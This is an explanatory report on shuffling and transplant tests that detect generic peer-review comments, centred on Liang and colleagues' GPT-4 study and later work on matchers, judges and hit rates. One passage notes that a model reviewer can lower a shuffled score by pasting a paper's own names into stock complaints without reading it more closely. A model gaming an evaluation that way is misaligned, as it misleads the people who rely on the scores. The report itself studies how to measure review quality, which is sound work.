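# Shuffling and Transplant Tests for Generic Peer Review Comments

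## What a generic review comment is and how comparison across papers exposes it

A generic review comment is a remark in a peer review, such as "please test the method on more datasets", that would fit many papers about as well as the one under review. In peer review, which most journals and scientific conferences use before they publish a paper, a few researchers who know the field list the paper's faults and advise the editors whether to accept it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to produce credible reviews of whole papers around 2023. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists generic feedback among the known weaknesses of models that work from a prompt alone.

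Much of the evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference where three to five reviewers usually read each paper. According to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025), each reviewer writes a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions for the authors, and gives numerical scores. The search for generic comments focuses mostly on the weaknesses and questions, because authors learn from these what to change.

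Checking whether a comment would fit other papers requires other papers to compare, and preferably their reviews. ICLR supplies both. It posts its anonymous reviews on a public website, OpenReview, and keeps them there even when it rejects the paper. The Nature journals are a second source and cover many more sciences. Their publisher, Springer Nature, announced in *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025) that *Nature* would publish the reviewers' reports with every accepted research paper submitted from June 2025 on. *Nature Communications* began offering this as an option in 2016 and has done it for all direct submissions since 2022. These journals keep reports on rejected papers private, so a collection from them lacks the reviews of the weakest work.

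### Why generic comments are a problem

A generic comment can be true and still give an author little to act on. *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive* (Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reviewer who complained that "the number of baselines is a bit small" (baselines are the rival methods that a paper compares its own with). The complaint scored 2 out of 5 for actionability, the paper's term for how easily an author can turn a comment into a definite change. An author can guess from it that the paper needs more baselines, but can't tell which ones to add or what the comparison should settle.

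A model reviewer can ask for more datasets without having taken in anything from the paper, and so can a tired human. This matters because model reviewers are often graded by counting how many of their comments a human reviewer of the same paper also made. Since human reviewers also make this request, a program that asked every author for more datasets would match some human comments, and its score would look like evidence that it had read the papers.

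A stock remark is not always a failure, though. ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide includes two sample reviews as models of good practice. In one, the reviewer asks how a square disappears between two lines of a proof on page 18, a question specific to that paper. The same reviewer also asks for performance graphs in several domains, a request that would fit many other papers.

### Four comments on one paper

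An invented example will serve for the rest of the report. A paper presents a neural network that forecasts river floods a day ahead. Its authors trained the network on Basin40, a dataset of rainfall and water levels from 40 rivers, and they claim that it also works on rivers absent from the training data. They ran no tests on any other dataset. Reviewers leave these four comments:

| Name | Comment | Generic or specific | Grounded | Correct |
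|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets comment | "The experiments are limited. The authors should test the method on more datasets." | Generic | No | Yes |
| Velm comment | "The authors claim in Section 4 that the test rivers are new to the network, but in Table 1 the Velm is both a training river and a test river. Remove it and rerun the test." | Specific | Yes | Yes |
| Rainfall comment | "Equation 2 feeds the network the rainfall of the very day it is forecasting, which no real forecaster would have." | Specific | Yes | No |
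| Basin40 comment | "It is unclear how sensitive the results on Basin40 are to the choice of hyperparameters." | Generic | In name only | Yes |

The rainfall comment is false because Equation 2 uses only rainfall from the seven days before the forecast. The Basin40 comment is fair but limited. The authors tried only one combination of hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers fix before training, such as how fast the network learns.

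In the table, a *specific* comment fits its own paper and few others. A *grounded* comment points to an identifiable part of the paper, such as a section, a table or a claim. A *correct* comment describes the paper accurately and makes a valid criticism.

Most confusion about the tests comes from treating these properties as the same. A specific comment can be wrong, as the rainfall comment shows. *MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers to rate machine-written comments separately for accuracy and for whether a comment "could apply to many papers". Its guidelines give the example of a complaint that a paper lacks tests of statistical significance. The complaint is accurate for a paper that has none, slightly inaccurate for a paper that tests one or two of its results, and badly wrong for a paper that tests them all, but its wording is equally generic in each case.

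Length is no guide either. D'Arcy and colleagues warned their raters that a comment can be verbose without being specific, and the reverse.

Grounding is closer to specificity, and many rating schemes merge them. Sadallah and colleagues give a single score for whether a comment identifies a part of the paper and spells out what is wrong with it, and *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) has a similar combined category. But the Basin40 comment is stock even though it contains a pointer. And if the reviewer had written only "one river is in both the training and the test data", without pointing to Section 4 and Table 1, the comment would still fit hardly any other paper. Raters can also disagree about whether a comment contains a pointer, as those hired by Sadallah and colleagues did over remarks such as "The method is only tested on two datasets", which names no section but which an author could probably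 place.

Real machine-written reviews contain comments like the Basin40 one. D'Arcy and colleagues print an example from their own system, which runs several copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 together. The comment lists six rival methods, all taken from the paper under review, and then recommends a comparison with other state-of-the-art methods without naming any. The list shows that the system had the paper as input, but the request would suit nearly any paper in that subfield.

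Whether a comment fits "many papers" depends on which papers it is compared with. A request to account for melting snow would fit most papers on river forecasting but none on machine translation. A comment can therefore look specific simply because the tester chose papers from distant fields.

### The tests in outline

Rating schemes of the kind just described look at one comment at a time. The tests in this report bring in other papers:

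- In a shuffling test, researchers re-pair whole reviews with other papers and measure how far their agreement with those papers' human reviews falls.
- In a transplant test, they move one review or comment to another paper and ask whether it still fits.
- With an inverse-frequency score, of which ITF-IDF is one version, they count how often a comment recurs in reviews of other papers and give more credit the rarer it is.
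- With cross-paper similarity, they compute how alike the reviews of different papers are on average.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, explain the reasoning behind shuffling. If a model writes only comments that would suit any paper, its reviews should agree with human reviews equally well after being reassigned to the wrong papers. Any drop in agreement is evidence that the comments are not all generic, and for GPT-4 the drop was steep.

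Suppose someone moves the four invented comments to a paper on machine translation. The datasets comment still fits if that paper's experiments are also rather limited. The Velm and rainfall comments both fail immediately, and the test can't distinguish between them because it doesn't check either one against the flood paper. A cross-paper test can at best identify specific comments, so a reader still has to check them against the original paper to see which are correct.

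The Basin40 comment doesn't fit the translation paper as written, because Basin40 doesn't appear in that paper, but it fits perfectly if Basin40 is replaced with the name of that paper's dataset. Whether a test flags the comment as generic depends on how the person or program making the comparison treats names.

### Text embeddings and cosine similarity

Cross-paper similarity requires a number for how alike two texts are, and researchers usually get it from embeddings. A text embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a neural network computes from a text. The network's makers train it so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and the usual measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

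$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides out the lengths of the arrows, so that only their directions count. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which is close to the maximum of 1, so they point in nearly the same direction. (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0, which means they are at a right angle.

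Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, apply this to reviews. They turn each review into one embedding, compute the cosine similarity between pairs of reviews of different papers, and average the results. One of their examples of a question that applies to any paper is "can you provide more details". A reviewer who asks this in every review should raise the average.

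Two reviews can also score as similar for reasons other than raising the same problem. Baumann and colleagues note that embeddings capture patterns of language along with meaning, so two reviews in the same house style come out closer than their content warrants. For this reason, Gusev (2026) argues in *Twice-Told Critiques* that the similarity of whole reviews cannot establish that two reviewers raised the same problem. All reviews of machine learning papers also discuss datasets, baselines and experiments, which alone makes them somewhat similar. A cosine similarity of 0.5 between two reviews therefore means little by itself. The informative comparison is between two groups of reviewers, on similar papers, with the same embedding network.

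### Models as judges

The other tests require deciding whether a comment fits a paper or whether two comments make the same point, and no formula can decide this. People can, but expert time is expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead, called a model judge. It receives the text to be rated, written instructions and usually a scale, and it returns a score or a choice between two texts.

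Much depends on the judge's instructions. In *ActReview* (2026), the judge scores two texts side by side from 0 to 5. It is told to mark down any suggestion that amounts to "add more details" and, under a separate rule, any suggestion that invents content the paper does not have. The datasets comment would lose points under the first rule and the rainfall comment under the second. Other researchers train a judge instead. Sadallah and colleagues trained judges on 10,000 comments scored by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and checked them against 1,430 comments scored by humans. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) reuses one of these judges to score how well reviews refer to particular parts of a paper.

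The judge's input matters as much. The judge that Sadallah and colleagues trained reads only the comment, so it can notice that the rainfall comment cites an equation but not that the comment misdescribes it. In a transplant test, the judge needs at least some description of the other paper, because otherwise it can only guess whether the comment fits.

Model judges can also be biased toward texts in a certain position, longer texts and certain styles, according to Wu and colleagues, who add that the verdict can change with the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt. The length bias is a particular worry here because a wordy comment can easily pass for a specific one. One common precaution is to use several judges. *ProReviewer* (2026) combines the scores of three, none of which served as the base model for the systems it compares against.

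A matcher has a narrower job than a general judge, since it only decides whether two comments make the same point. The stricter it is, the less credit a stock remark can get. If a human reviewer of the flood paper wrote, "Every river in Basin40 is European, so the authors should add data from a monsoon climate," a lenient matcher would pair this with the datasets comment, since both are requests for more data. The matcher that D'Arcy and colleagues built would probably reject this pair, because it accepts a machine-written comment only if it is at least as specific as the human one. Gusev's rule is also strict, and requires the same problem in the same element of the paper.

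## Shuffling whole reviews and counting matches with human comments

In the shuffling test that Liang and colleagues ran in 2023, GPT-4 wrote the reviews, reduced every review to a list of criticisms, and matched the criticisms. The study came out as a preprint that year and in *NEJM AI* in July 2024. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the results cover only one model with one prompt in 2023, not today's model reviewers.

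### From a paper to a list of criticisms

The researchers collected 3,096 papers from 15 Nature-family journals, with 8,745 human reviews, and 1,709 papers from ICLR 2022 and 2023, with about 6,500 reviews. The journals had accepted all the Nature-family papers. Of the ICLR papers, 425 were rejected and another 369 were withdrawn after the reviews came in. The researchers avoided older papers because GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021 and might have included reviews from before that date.

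A program extracted the text from each PDF and gave GPT-4 only the first 6,500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with the title, abstract, and figure and table captions placed before the main text. It cut the text there because GPT-4 could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, including its answer. An average ICLR paper has about 5,800 tokens and fits, but an average Nature-family paper has about 12,400, so GPT-4 reviewed many of those from roughly half the text.

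The prompt asked GPT-4 for a review outline in four parts: significance and novelty, reasons to accept, reasons to reject, and suggestions for improvement. It also told GPT-4 to "Be as specific and detailed as possible". Without that instruction, GPT-4's comments might have been more generic.

GPT-4 then listed the criticisms in each review, whether GPT-4 or a human had written it. Each entry had a label, a short summary and the passage it came from. The researchers left praise out.

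Two of the researchers checked these lists for 639 reviews, 150 by GPT-4 and 489 by humans. GPT-4 had extracted 2,634 criticisms correctly, missed 110, and listed 63 that were wrong or wrongly split. This gives a precision (the share of listed criticisms that were right) of 0.977 and a recall (the share of real criticisms that GPT-4 found) of 0.960. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score,

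$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

which is 0.968 here. Extraction was the easy part.

### Matching the lists

The researchers compared two reviews by giving GPT-4 both lists of criticisms. It returned the pairs it identified as matches, each with a reason and a similarity rating from 5 to 10. The prompt defined a 6 as two criticisms that share a theme but differ in perspective or suggestion, and a 7 as two that largely agree and differ only in details. In early trials GPT-4 was too lenient, and pairs it rated 5 or 6 often didn't convince human readers, so the researchers kept only pairs rated 7 or higher. The datasets comment and the request for data from a monsoon climate would be rated close to this cutoff, so a one-point difference would decide whether they counted as a match.

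Three of the researchers checked GPT-4's matching by hand. Without seeing its answers, they compared 12,035 pairs of criticisms from 760 pairs of reviews and found 780 matches. GPT-4 found 685 of those and added 197 that the humans rejected, giving a precision of 0.777, a recall of 0.878 and an F1 of 0.824. People don't fully agree about matches either. On 800 pairs that three annotators each labelled, any two of them agreed 89.8% of the time.

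These figures imply that GPT-4 reported 882 matches where people saw 780, about 13% too many. A check in the journal version also suggests that the automatic matcher overcounts. Four human annotators compared reviews for 400 Nature-family papers without the matcher, and Liang and colleagues report 28% overlap between GPT-4 and a human reviewer, slightly below the automatic figure of 30.85%.

The headline measure is the hit rate:

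$$\text{hit rate}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}$$

Here *A* is the list of criticisms from the review under test, *B* is the list from a human review, and $|A\cap B|$ is the number of criticisms in *A* that have a match in *B*. If GPT-4 makes three criticisms and the human reviewer also made two of them, the hit rate is 2/3. The same rate was computed for pairs of human reviewers of the same paper. Because human reviews vary in length, the researchers used only the first *N* comments from the first human, where *N* is the number of comments GPT-4 made on that paper. Three other measures of overlap, which divide the number of matches by something other than the length of *A*, gave similar results.

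### The shuffle, and a small one by hand

For the shuffle, the researchers compared GPT-4's review of one paper with the human reviews of another. For a Nature-family paper, they drew the other paper at random from the same journal and subject category. The five categories are broad, and one covers all of the biological sciences. For an ICLR paper, the other could be any paper in their collection from the same year's conference.

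The null hypothesis was that GPT-4 mostly writes generic comments, so shuffling the reviews would hardly lower the hit rate.

This example shows the arithmetic of a shuffle with three invented machine learning papers that could have been submitted to ICLR in the same year. The flood paper's model review consists of the four comments from earlier.

| Paper | Model reviewer's comments | Human reviewer's comments |
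|---|---|---|
| River floods | Datasets comment; Velm comment; rainfall comment; Basin40 comment | The Velm is in both the training and test data; use more datasets; the introduction is too long |
| Machine translation | Use more datasets; some test sentences come from a book in the training data; no fluent speaker judged the output; Section 3 is hard to follow | Use more datasets; no fluent speaker judged the output |
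| Tumour detection | Compare with more baselines; count the false alarms; Figure 3 is unclear; report the running cost | Count the false alarms; all the scans came from one hospital |

When each review is paired with its own paper, the model reviewer scores two hits out of four on the flood paper, two out of four on the translation paper and one out of four on the tumour paper. The average hit rate is 5/12, or 41.7%.

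The shuffle moves each model review down one row and the last one to the top. The flood review is now paired with the human review of the translation paper, and only the datasets comment matches, giving one hit out of four. The translation review has no hits against the human review of the tumour paper, and neither does the tumour review against the human review of the flood paper. The average falls to 1/12, or 8.3%.

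A more lenient matcher might pair "use more datasets" from the translation review with the human complaint that all the scans came from one hospital. That would double the shuffled rate to 16.7% and leave the original rate unchanged. The shuffled rate also doesn't measure the share of generic comments. Seven of the twelve model comments are generic by any reasonable reading, but only one of them matched a human comment after the shuffle.

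### What happened to GPT-4's hit rate

Liang and colleagues report these hit rates:

| Reviews compared | Nature family | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human reviewer of the same paper | 30.85% | 39.23% |
| GPT-4 and a human reviewer of another paper | 0.43% | 3.91% |
| Two human reviewers of the same paper | 28.58% | 35.25% |
| Two human reviewers of different papers | No figure | No figure |

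On the Nature-family papers, shuffling removed nearly all of the agreement. About one GPT-4 comment in 230 still matched a comment by a reviewer of the wrong paper. On the ICLR papers, about one in 26 still matched, which is a tenth of the original hit rate. Both results contradict the null hypothesis, because a reviewer who made only stock comments could not lose 90% or more of their matches through shuffling.

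The two collections probably differ because all ICLR papers are about machine learning, and many of them could use another dataset or baseline. Two papers in the biological sciences category at *Nature* may have no methods in common, so a stock remark is less likely to fit both.

Matching errors can't account for much of this. In the hand check, GPT-4 wrongly matched 197 of the 11,255 pairs that humans had rejected, or 1.75%. In a typical comparison, each comment was checked against about four comments from the other review. If GPT-4 wrongly matched unrelated comments as often as related ones, the shuffled hit rate would have been around 7%, far above what the researchers found. Most of its mistakes must therefore involve comments on the same paper that are similar but make different points. GPT-4 might also have favoured its own phrasing when matching its own reviews, but that can't explain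 the fall because it would have done so both before and after the shuffle.

The 57.55% and 1.13% in the caption of the study's main figure are the shares of GPT-4's comments on Nature-family papers that matched at least one human reviewer of the paper, before and after shuffling. They are higher than the rates in the table above, which compare GPT-4 with one reviewer at a time, because a paper has nearly three reviews on average and each gives a comment another chance to match. The table's rates are the fair comparison for the overlap between two humans.

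The share of GPT-4's comments that match also depends on how good the paper is. At ICLR it was 30.63% for papers accepted as oral presentations, the highest grade, and 47.09% for rejected papers. The overlap between human reviewers followed the same pattern, at 23.54% and 43.80%. (The preprint's abstract gives 43.80% as the GPT-4 figure for rejected papers, but the body gives it as the human figure.) Liang and colleagues suggest that rejected papers have more obvious flaws, which everybody spots. That is plausible, but stock complaints such as "the experiments are limited" are also more often true of weak papers, so they would match more often there even if nobody had read more closely.

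A similar doubt applies to another of their findings. GPT-4 made 11.39% of the comments that only one human reviewer of a Nature-family paper had raised, and 31.67% of those that three or more had raised. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4 picks out the major problems, but comments that several people make independently could also include ones that people make about every paper. The shuffle partly answers this doubt for the Nature family, where so few matches survived it, but does less to answer it for ICLR.

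### The missing human control

The bottom row of the table is empty because Liang and colleagues never published a shuffle of human reviews. Their figures compare GPT-4 with humans, shuffled GPT-4 with humans, and humans with humans on the same paper, and the preprint's supplement has no shuffled human reviews either. We therefore can't tell whether a human reviewer would have kept more or less than the 3.91% that GPT-4 kept on ICLR. The researchers already had the human reviews and the matcher, so the control would have needed little more than extra calls to GPT-4.

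Two studies from late 2026 nearly supply it. To check a matcher, Gusev put together groups of four reviews, each of a different ICLR paper from the same year. The reviews in a group shared 0.2% of their problems for ICLR 2026 and 0.1% for ICLR 2027, compared with 12.0% and 21.3% for reviews of the same paper. Gusev also had four newer models each extract and match the criticisms in a smaller sample from conferences and journals. With these models, the overlap was 0.4% to 1.0% across papers and 11% to 15% on the same paper.

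People submitted these reviews but may not have written all of them. Gusev's detector flagged 45% of the 2026 reviews and 63% of the 2027 reviews as wholly or partly the work of a language model. Gusev's overlap figures also aren't directly comparable with those of Liang and colleagues. Both studies covered reviews from ICLR 2022 and 2023, but Liang and colleagues found that two human reviewers of one paper overlapped by 35.25%, while Gusev found 10.0% for 2022 and 10.8% for 2023. Gusev divides the number of shared problems by the length of the shorter list, which if anything raises the figure, so the gap must come mostly from how the two studies split and match comments. Gusev's shuffled rate of 0.2% under a strict matching rule is therefore not evidence that human reviews would have scored below GPT-4's 3.91% under a looser one.

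Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, offer a cleaner comparison because the reviews they used predate ChatGPT. They used 300 papers from ICLR 2022 and 298 from NeurIPS 2021, another large machine learning conference. To design a checklist for reviewers, they needed to know which concerns recur more among reviewers of the same paper than among reviewers of different papers.

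A language model split the reviews into separate claims, and the researchers kept only facts and requests that a reader could check against the paper itself. They removed numbers, symbols and rare method names, then grouped similar claims into a tree. Cutting the tree near the root gives a few broad items, such as whether the comparisons with other methods are adequate. Cutting it near the leaves gives thousands of narrow ones, such as whether the paper reports experiments on certain named datasets. Two reviewers agree on a claim if both raised something under the same item, so the measure works like a hit rate in which the cut sets how closely comments must match.

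| Number of items | ICLR 2022, same paper | ICLR 2022, different papers | NeurIPS 2021, same paper | NeurIPS 2021, different papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.9% | 27.2% | 22.1% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 28.8% | 15.9% | 16.2% | 6.1% |
| 500 | 15.8% | 4.2% | 8.7% | 1.4% |
| 2,000 | 10.9% | 1.2% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| 6,000 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

With 50 broad items, human reviewers at ICLR kept 70% of their agreement when the papers differed. With 2,000 items they kept 11%, close to the 10% that GPT-4 kept in the shuffle, and with 6,000 they kept 5%. The same human reviews can therefore look mostly generic or almost entirely specific, depending on how finely the matcher distinguishes between comments. Nobody knows which row of this table corresponds to GPT-4's rule of "7 or higher", and Liu and colleagues had filtered the claims first, so the similarity between 10% and 11% doesn't show that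 GPT-4 was as specific as a human.

### What authors thought of GPT-4's comments

Liang and colleagues also recruited 308 researchers in AI and computational biology from 110 US institutions to test their system. Each researcher uploaded a paper of their own, received GPT-4's review by email and filled in a survey. Of the respondents, 57.4% found the feedback helpful or very helpful.

On specificity they were much less kind. The journal version gives the full split of answers in a figure:

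| Compared with human feedback, GPT-4's was | Share of authors |
|---|---|
| Much less specific than most | 35.1% |
| Less specific than many, but more than some | 32.8% |
| As specific | 17.9% |
| More specific than many, but less than some | 14.0% |
| Much more specific than most | 0.3% |

About two thirds of the authors thus placed GPT-4 below many or most human reviewers. In the running text, Liang and colleagues quote the middle three answers (with slightly different percentages for two of them) as further evidence that language models can write non-generic reviews. They leave out the most common answer, at 35.1%. Only 17.5% of the authors picked the lowest category for helpfulness, so specificity seems to have been a particular weakness and not just part of general dissatisfaction.

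The written answers fit this. One author called GPT-4's reasons "too vague and not domain specific". Another said the feedback lacked a deep critique of their model's design, which a human expert in the area would probably have given. Liang and colleagues call the difficulty of producing specific and actionable feedback the system's most important limitation. Stanford HAI's own news item, *Researchers Use GPT-4 To Generate Feedback on Scientific Manuscripts* (2023), relays the warning that the feedback can be "generic" and may miss a paper's deeper technical problems.

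The survey has limits as evidence. The participants volunteered, and people who volunteer to try a new AI tool are probably curious about it, which if anything should have raised their ratings. They compared the one review in front of them with their memory of human reviews in general. Some also pointed out that human reviewers are often generic too.

GPT-4 and human reviewers tended to comment on different topics. Two annotators with a background in machine learning sorted their comments on 500 ICLR papers into 11 topics. GPT-4 asked for experiments on more datasets 2.19 times as often as humans did, and commented on the implications of the research 7.27 times as often. Human reviewers asked for ablations, experiments that remove one component of a method to find out what it contributes, 6.71 times as often as GPT-4 did. They were also 10.69 times as likely to comment on novelty.

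A useful request for an ablation normally names a component of the paper's own method, while a request for more datasets need not. A useful comment on novelty requires some knowledge of earlier papers. GPT-4 therefore tended to comment on topics where stock comments are easy to write, though the topic alone doesn't determine whether a comment is generic. The preprint's supplement includes GPT-4's remark that "The authors should provide more details about the experimental setup to ensure reproducibility" alongside a human reviewer's suggestion, on the same topic, to release the code. That suggestion would fit about as many papers as GPT-4's remark.

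The survey and the shuffle can both be right. The shuffle counts only comments that matched a human reviewer's, which were fewer than a third of GPT-4's comments on Nature-family papers when compared with one reviewer at a time. The surveyed authors read all the comments, including the 42% that matched none of the paper's reviewers. They may also have meant something else by "specific", since a comment can concern a problem that only one paper has and still be too shallow to help its author fix it. GPT-4 has done worse on other measures than on the shuffle, including a low score on ITF-IDF.

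### The journal version and newer models

The shuffled hit rates in *NEJM AI* are the same as in the preprint. The journal version adds 666 submissions to *eLife*, a life sciences journal, where GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's by 32.07% and two human reviewers' comments overlapped by 30.58%. On 425 health science papers from the Nature family, the figures were 31.48% and 27.91%. These additions extend the same-paper comparison to more fields, but the article reports no new shuffle with them. The heading over the shuffle nonetheless changed from a claim that a language model "could generate non-generic feedbacks" to the stronger claim that such models "Generate Paper-Specific Feedback".

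Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the study, also reports hit rates for other models on 500 papers from each collection. These reviews weren't shuffled either. Two 2023 versions of GPT-4 scored 41.5% and 42.6% on ICLR. Two open models of the time did far worse, with Llama 2 at 13.0% and Falcon at 15.9%, and both stayed below 8% on Nature-family papers. Shuffling would have been more interesting for these two than for GPT-4, because a weak model's occasional matches with human comments may come from stock remarks alone, in which case a rate like Llama 2's 13% would hardly drop. In a pilot on 500 Nature-family papers, a version of GPT-4 that could also see the figures raised the hit rate from 31% to 43%, but the thesis doesn't give a shuffled rate for the pilot.

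No later study appears to have repeated the shuffle with a newer model. The closest is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which redid the same-paper comparison with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on 82 papers from Nature-family journals. The models worked as agents that could open the full text, the supplementary files and the authors' code, and each gave up to five criticisms per paper. Two criticisms counted as the same only if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4 did the matching and agreed with human labels on 92.7% of 164 test pairs.

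One AI reviewer covered 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms on average, and a second human covered 25.8%. The rough parity that Liang and colleagues found between GPT-4 and humans therefore held up with better models and a stricter definition of a match. However, they measured the share of the model's comments that matched a human's, while these figures are shares of the human's comments.

Kim and colleagues also found that two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped by 20.9%, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers may have found the same real faults, or they may have made the same stock remarks. The analysis can't separate these explanations because it compares only reviewers of the same paper. Shuffling reviews across papers could partly separate them, since if the AI reviewers share stock remarks, some overlap should remain between their reviews of different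 papers.

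## What a fall in overlap after shuffling shows

When Liang and colleagues moved GPT-4's reviews to other papers, the number of matches with human reviewers fell by at least nine tenths. This doesn't show that nine tenths of GPT-4's comments were specific.

### What the two hit rates reveal

The model below is an illustration made up for this explanation and doesn't come from any of the studies. Suppose that a share $g$ of a reviewer's comments is generic, and that a generic comment matches something in a human review with chance $q$, whichever paper the human was reading. The other comments are specific. Each matches a human review of its own paper with chance $p$ and never matches a review of another paper. The expected hit rates are then

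$$\text{own paper}=gq+(1-g)p\qquad\qquad\text{other paper}=gq$$

If every comment is generic, $g$ is 1 and the two rates are equal. GPT-4's rate fell after shuffling from 39.23% to 3.91% on ICLR papers and from 30.85% to 0.43% on Nature-family papers, so the test rejects the hypothesis that all its comments were generic in this sense.

It can't tell us $g$, though, because there are two equations and three unknowns. A shuffled rate of 3.91% could come from a few generic comments that match often or from many that rarely match:

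| Papers | If $q$ is | then $g$ is | and $p$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 50% | 8% | 38% |
| ICLR | 10% | 39% | 58% |
| ICLR | 6.1% | 64% | 98% |
| Nature family | 50% | 1% | 31% |
| Nature family | 10% | 4% | 32% |
| Nature family | 1% | 43% | 53% |

The only firm limits come from $p$ and $q$ being at most 100%. On ICLR, specific comments must account for the 35.32 points of overlap that GPT-4 lost, so at least 35.32% of its comments were specific. The generic share could be from 4% to 65% on ICLR, and from 0.4% to 70% on the Nature family.

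Low values of $q$ are plausible. GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research far more often than human reviewers did. A request to discuss the broader implications would fit almost any paper, but it would match few human reviews, even those of the paper it was written for. A review could consist largely of such remarks and still have a low shuffled rate.

Researchers could estimate $q$ if the other paper has several human reviews. They would take the comments that match one reviewer of the wrong paper and count how many also match a second reviewer of that paper. If the two humans wrote independently, that share is $q$. Liang and colleagues had an average of nearly three human reviews per Nature-family paper and nearly four per ICLR paper, but they don't report these double matches. (The estimate would be rough in any case. The most popular stock comments would be overrepresented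 among the first matches, which would make $q$ look too high and $g$ too low.)

### Stock comments that happen to be true

The algebra also assumes that a generic comment matches human comments as often on any other paper as on its own. In practice, a reviewer usually complains about too few datasets because the paper has few, which makes a human who reads the same paper more likely to complain as well.

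Suppose a model reviewer only makes complaints from a stock list of 50. Five of them are true of each paper, a different five each time, and the model makes all five. The paper's human reviewer makes two of the five, so the model's hit rate is 2/5, or 40%. After the shuffle, the human review's two complaints are in effect a random draw from the 50, and the hit rate drops to 2/50, or 4%. GPT-4's hit rates on ICLR papers were almost exactly the same.

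Yet every comment in this example is generic, since each would fit a tenth of all papers, or about 500 of the 4,966 submitted to ICLR in 2023. The steep fall shows that the comments depend on the paper, which rules out a reviewer who sends every author the same list. The reviewer could still be picking the items that fit each paper from a list.

This explanation is less plausible for the Nature family. The hit rate there fell by a factor of 72, so each stock complaint would have to apply to only about one paper in 72. A complaint that fits so few papers is already fairly specific, unless the matcher misses the same complaint when it is phrased in a different paper's vocabulary.

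### How strict the matcher is

Kim and colleagues offer a useful way to describe strictness. They divide a comment into its target (the part of the paper it is about), its criticism (what is wrong there) and its evidence (whatever supports the criticism). Two comments can then be related in four ways:

- They have different targets.
- They share a target but make different criticisms. One reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars, and another objects to its colours.
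- They share a target and a criticism but use different evidence. Both reviewers say that the error bars are missing, and they cite different sentences from the methods section.
- They share all three, which makes them near-paraphrases.

Kim and colleagues count the last two as matches. This choice matters even when both reviewers read the same paper. A second human reviewer covered 43.8% of the first one's comments if sharing a target was enough, and 25.8% if the criticism also had to match. A single AI reviewer covered 64.2% and 27.1%, respectively. The AI reviewer therefore overlapped with the first human much more than the second human did when only targets had to match, but only slightly more when the criticism had to match too.

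Kim and colleagues' matching rule doesn't work across different papers. It requires two comments to have the same target, meaning a particular section, figure, equation or claim, and no two papers share one. If applied literally in a shuffling test, the rule wouldn't match two identical requests for more datasets, so overlap would fall close to zero whatever the reviewers had written. This doesn't affect Kim and colleagues' own results, because they compared only reviews of the same paper.

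Nouns cause a subtler version of the same problem. The Basin40 comment would fit the translation paper if only the dataset name were changed. If a human reviewer of that paper made the same complaint about its own dataset, a lenient matcher would pair the two comments, unlike a strict one. On the flood paper, both matchers would pair the Basin40 comment with a human's complaint about hyperparameters. A reviewer can therefore lower the shuffled rate without changing the original rate by adding the paper's own nouns to a stock complaint, without understanding the paper any better. In the algebra above, the comment moves from the generic share to the specific share.

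This is a concern for GPT-4's results because Liang and colleagues prompted it to be as specific as possible, and copying names from the paper is the easiest way to do that. One remedy is to remove the names before matching, as Liu and colleagues did with rare method names when they built their checklist.

Matching errors also do more damage after a shuffle, because there are so few true matches. In a hand-labelled test set, the model that Kim and colleagues used as a matcher found 87.1% of the true matches and wrongly accepted 3.2% of the other pairs. They allowed for these errors with a standard adjustment, the Rogan–Gladen correction:

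$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}-f}{s-f}$$

Here $s$ is the share of true matches that the matcher finds, and $f$ is the share of non-matches it wrongly accepts. With $s$ = 0.871 and $f$ = 0.032, the corrected figure of 3.4% for pairs of comments by two human reviewers corresponds to an observed rate of about 6%, so roughly half of the raw matches would be false. At the same error rate, the matcher would still accept 3.2% of pairs from shuffled reviews that had nothing in common. A shuffling test therefore needs its own error check on comments from different papers, where false matches may be much rarer.

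### Gusev's mixed groups of reviews

Gusev ran a check of this kind in November 2026, in a study of whether reviewers of the same paper increasingly repeat each other. This required identifying when two reviewers raise the same problem. One call to a language model lists the criticisms in each review. Another call takes the lists for all of a paper's reviews and groups the criticisms by problem.

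The mixed groups, in which every review is of a different paper, test whether the second step merges unrelated criticisms. Four language models processed the same sample of 510 ordinary groups and 90 mixed ones:

| Model | Overlap, same paper | Overlap, different papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| Sol 6.1 | 10.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14.8% | 0.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 14.7% | 1.0% |

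The even lower figures for ICLR alone, 0.2% for 2026 and 0.1% for 2027, come from a separate check with GPT-6 Luna.

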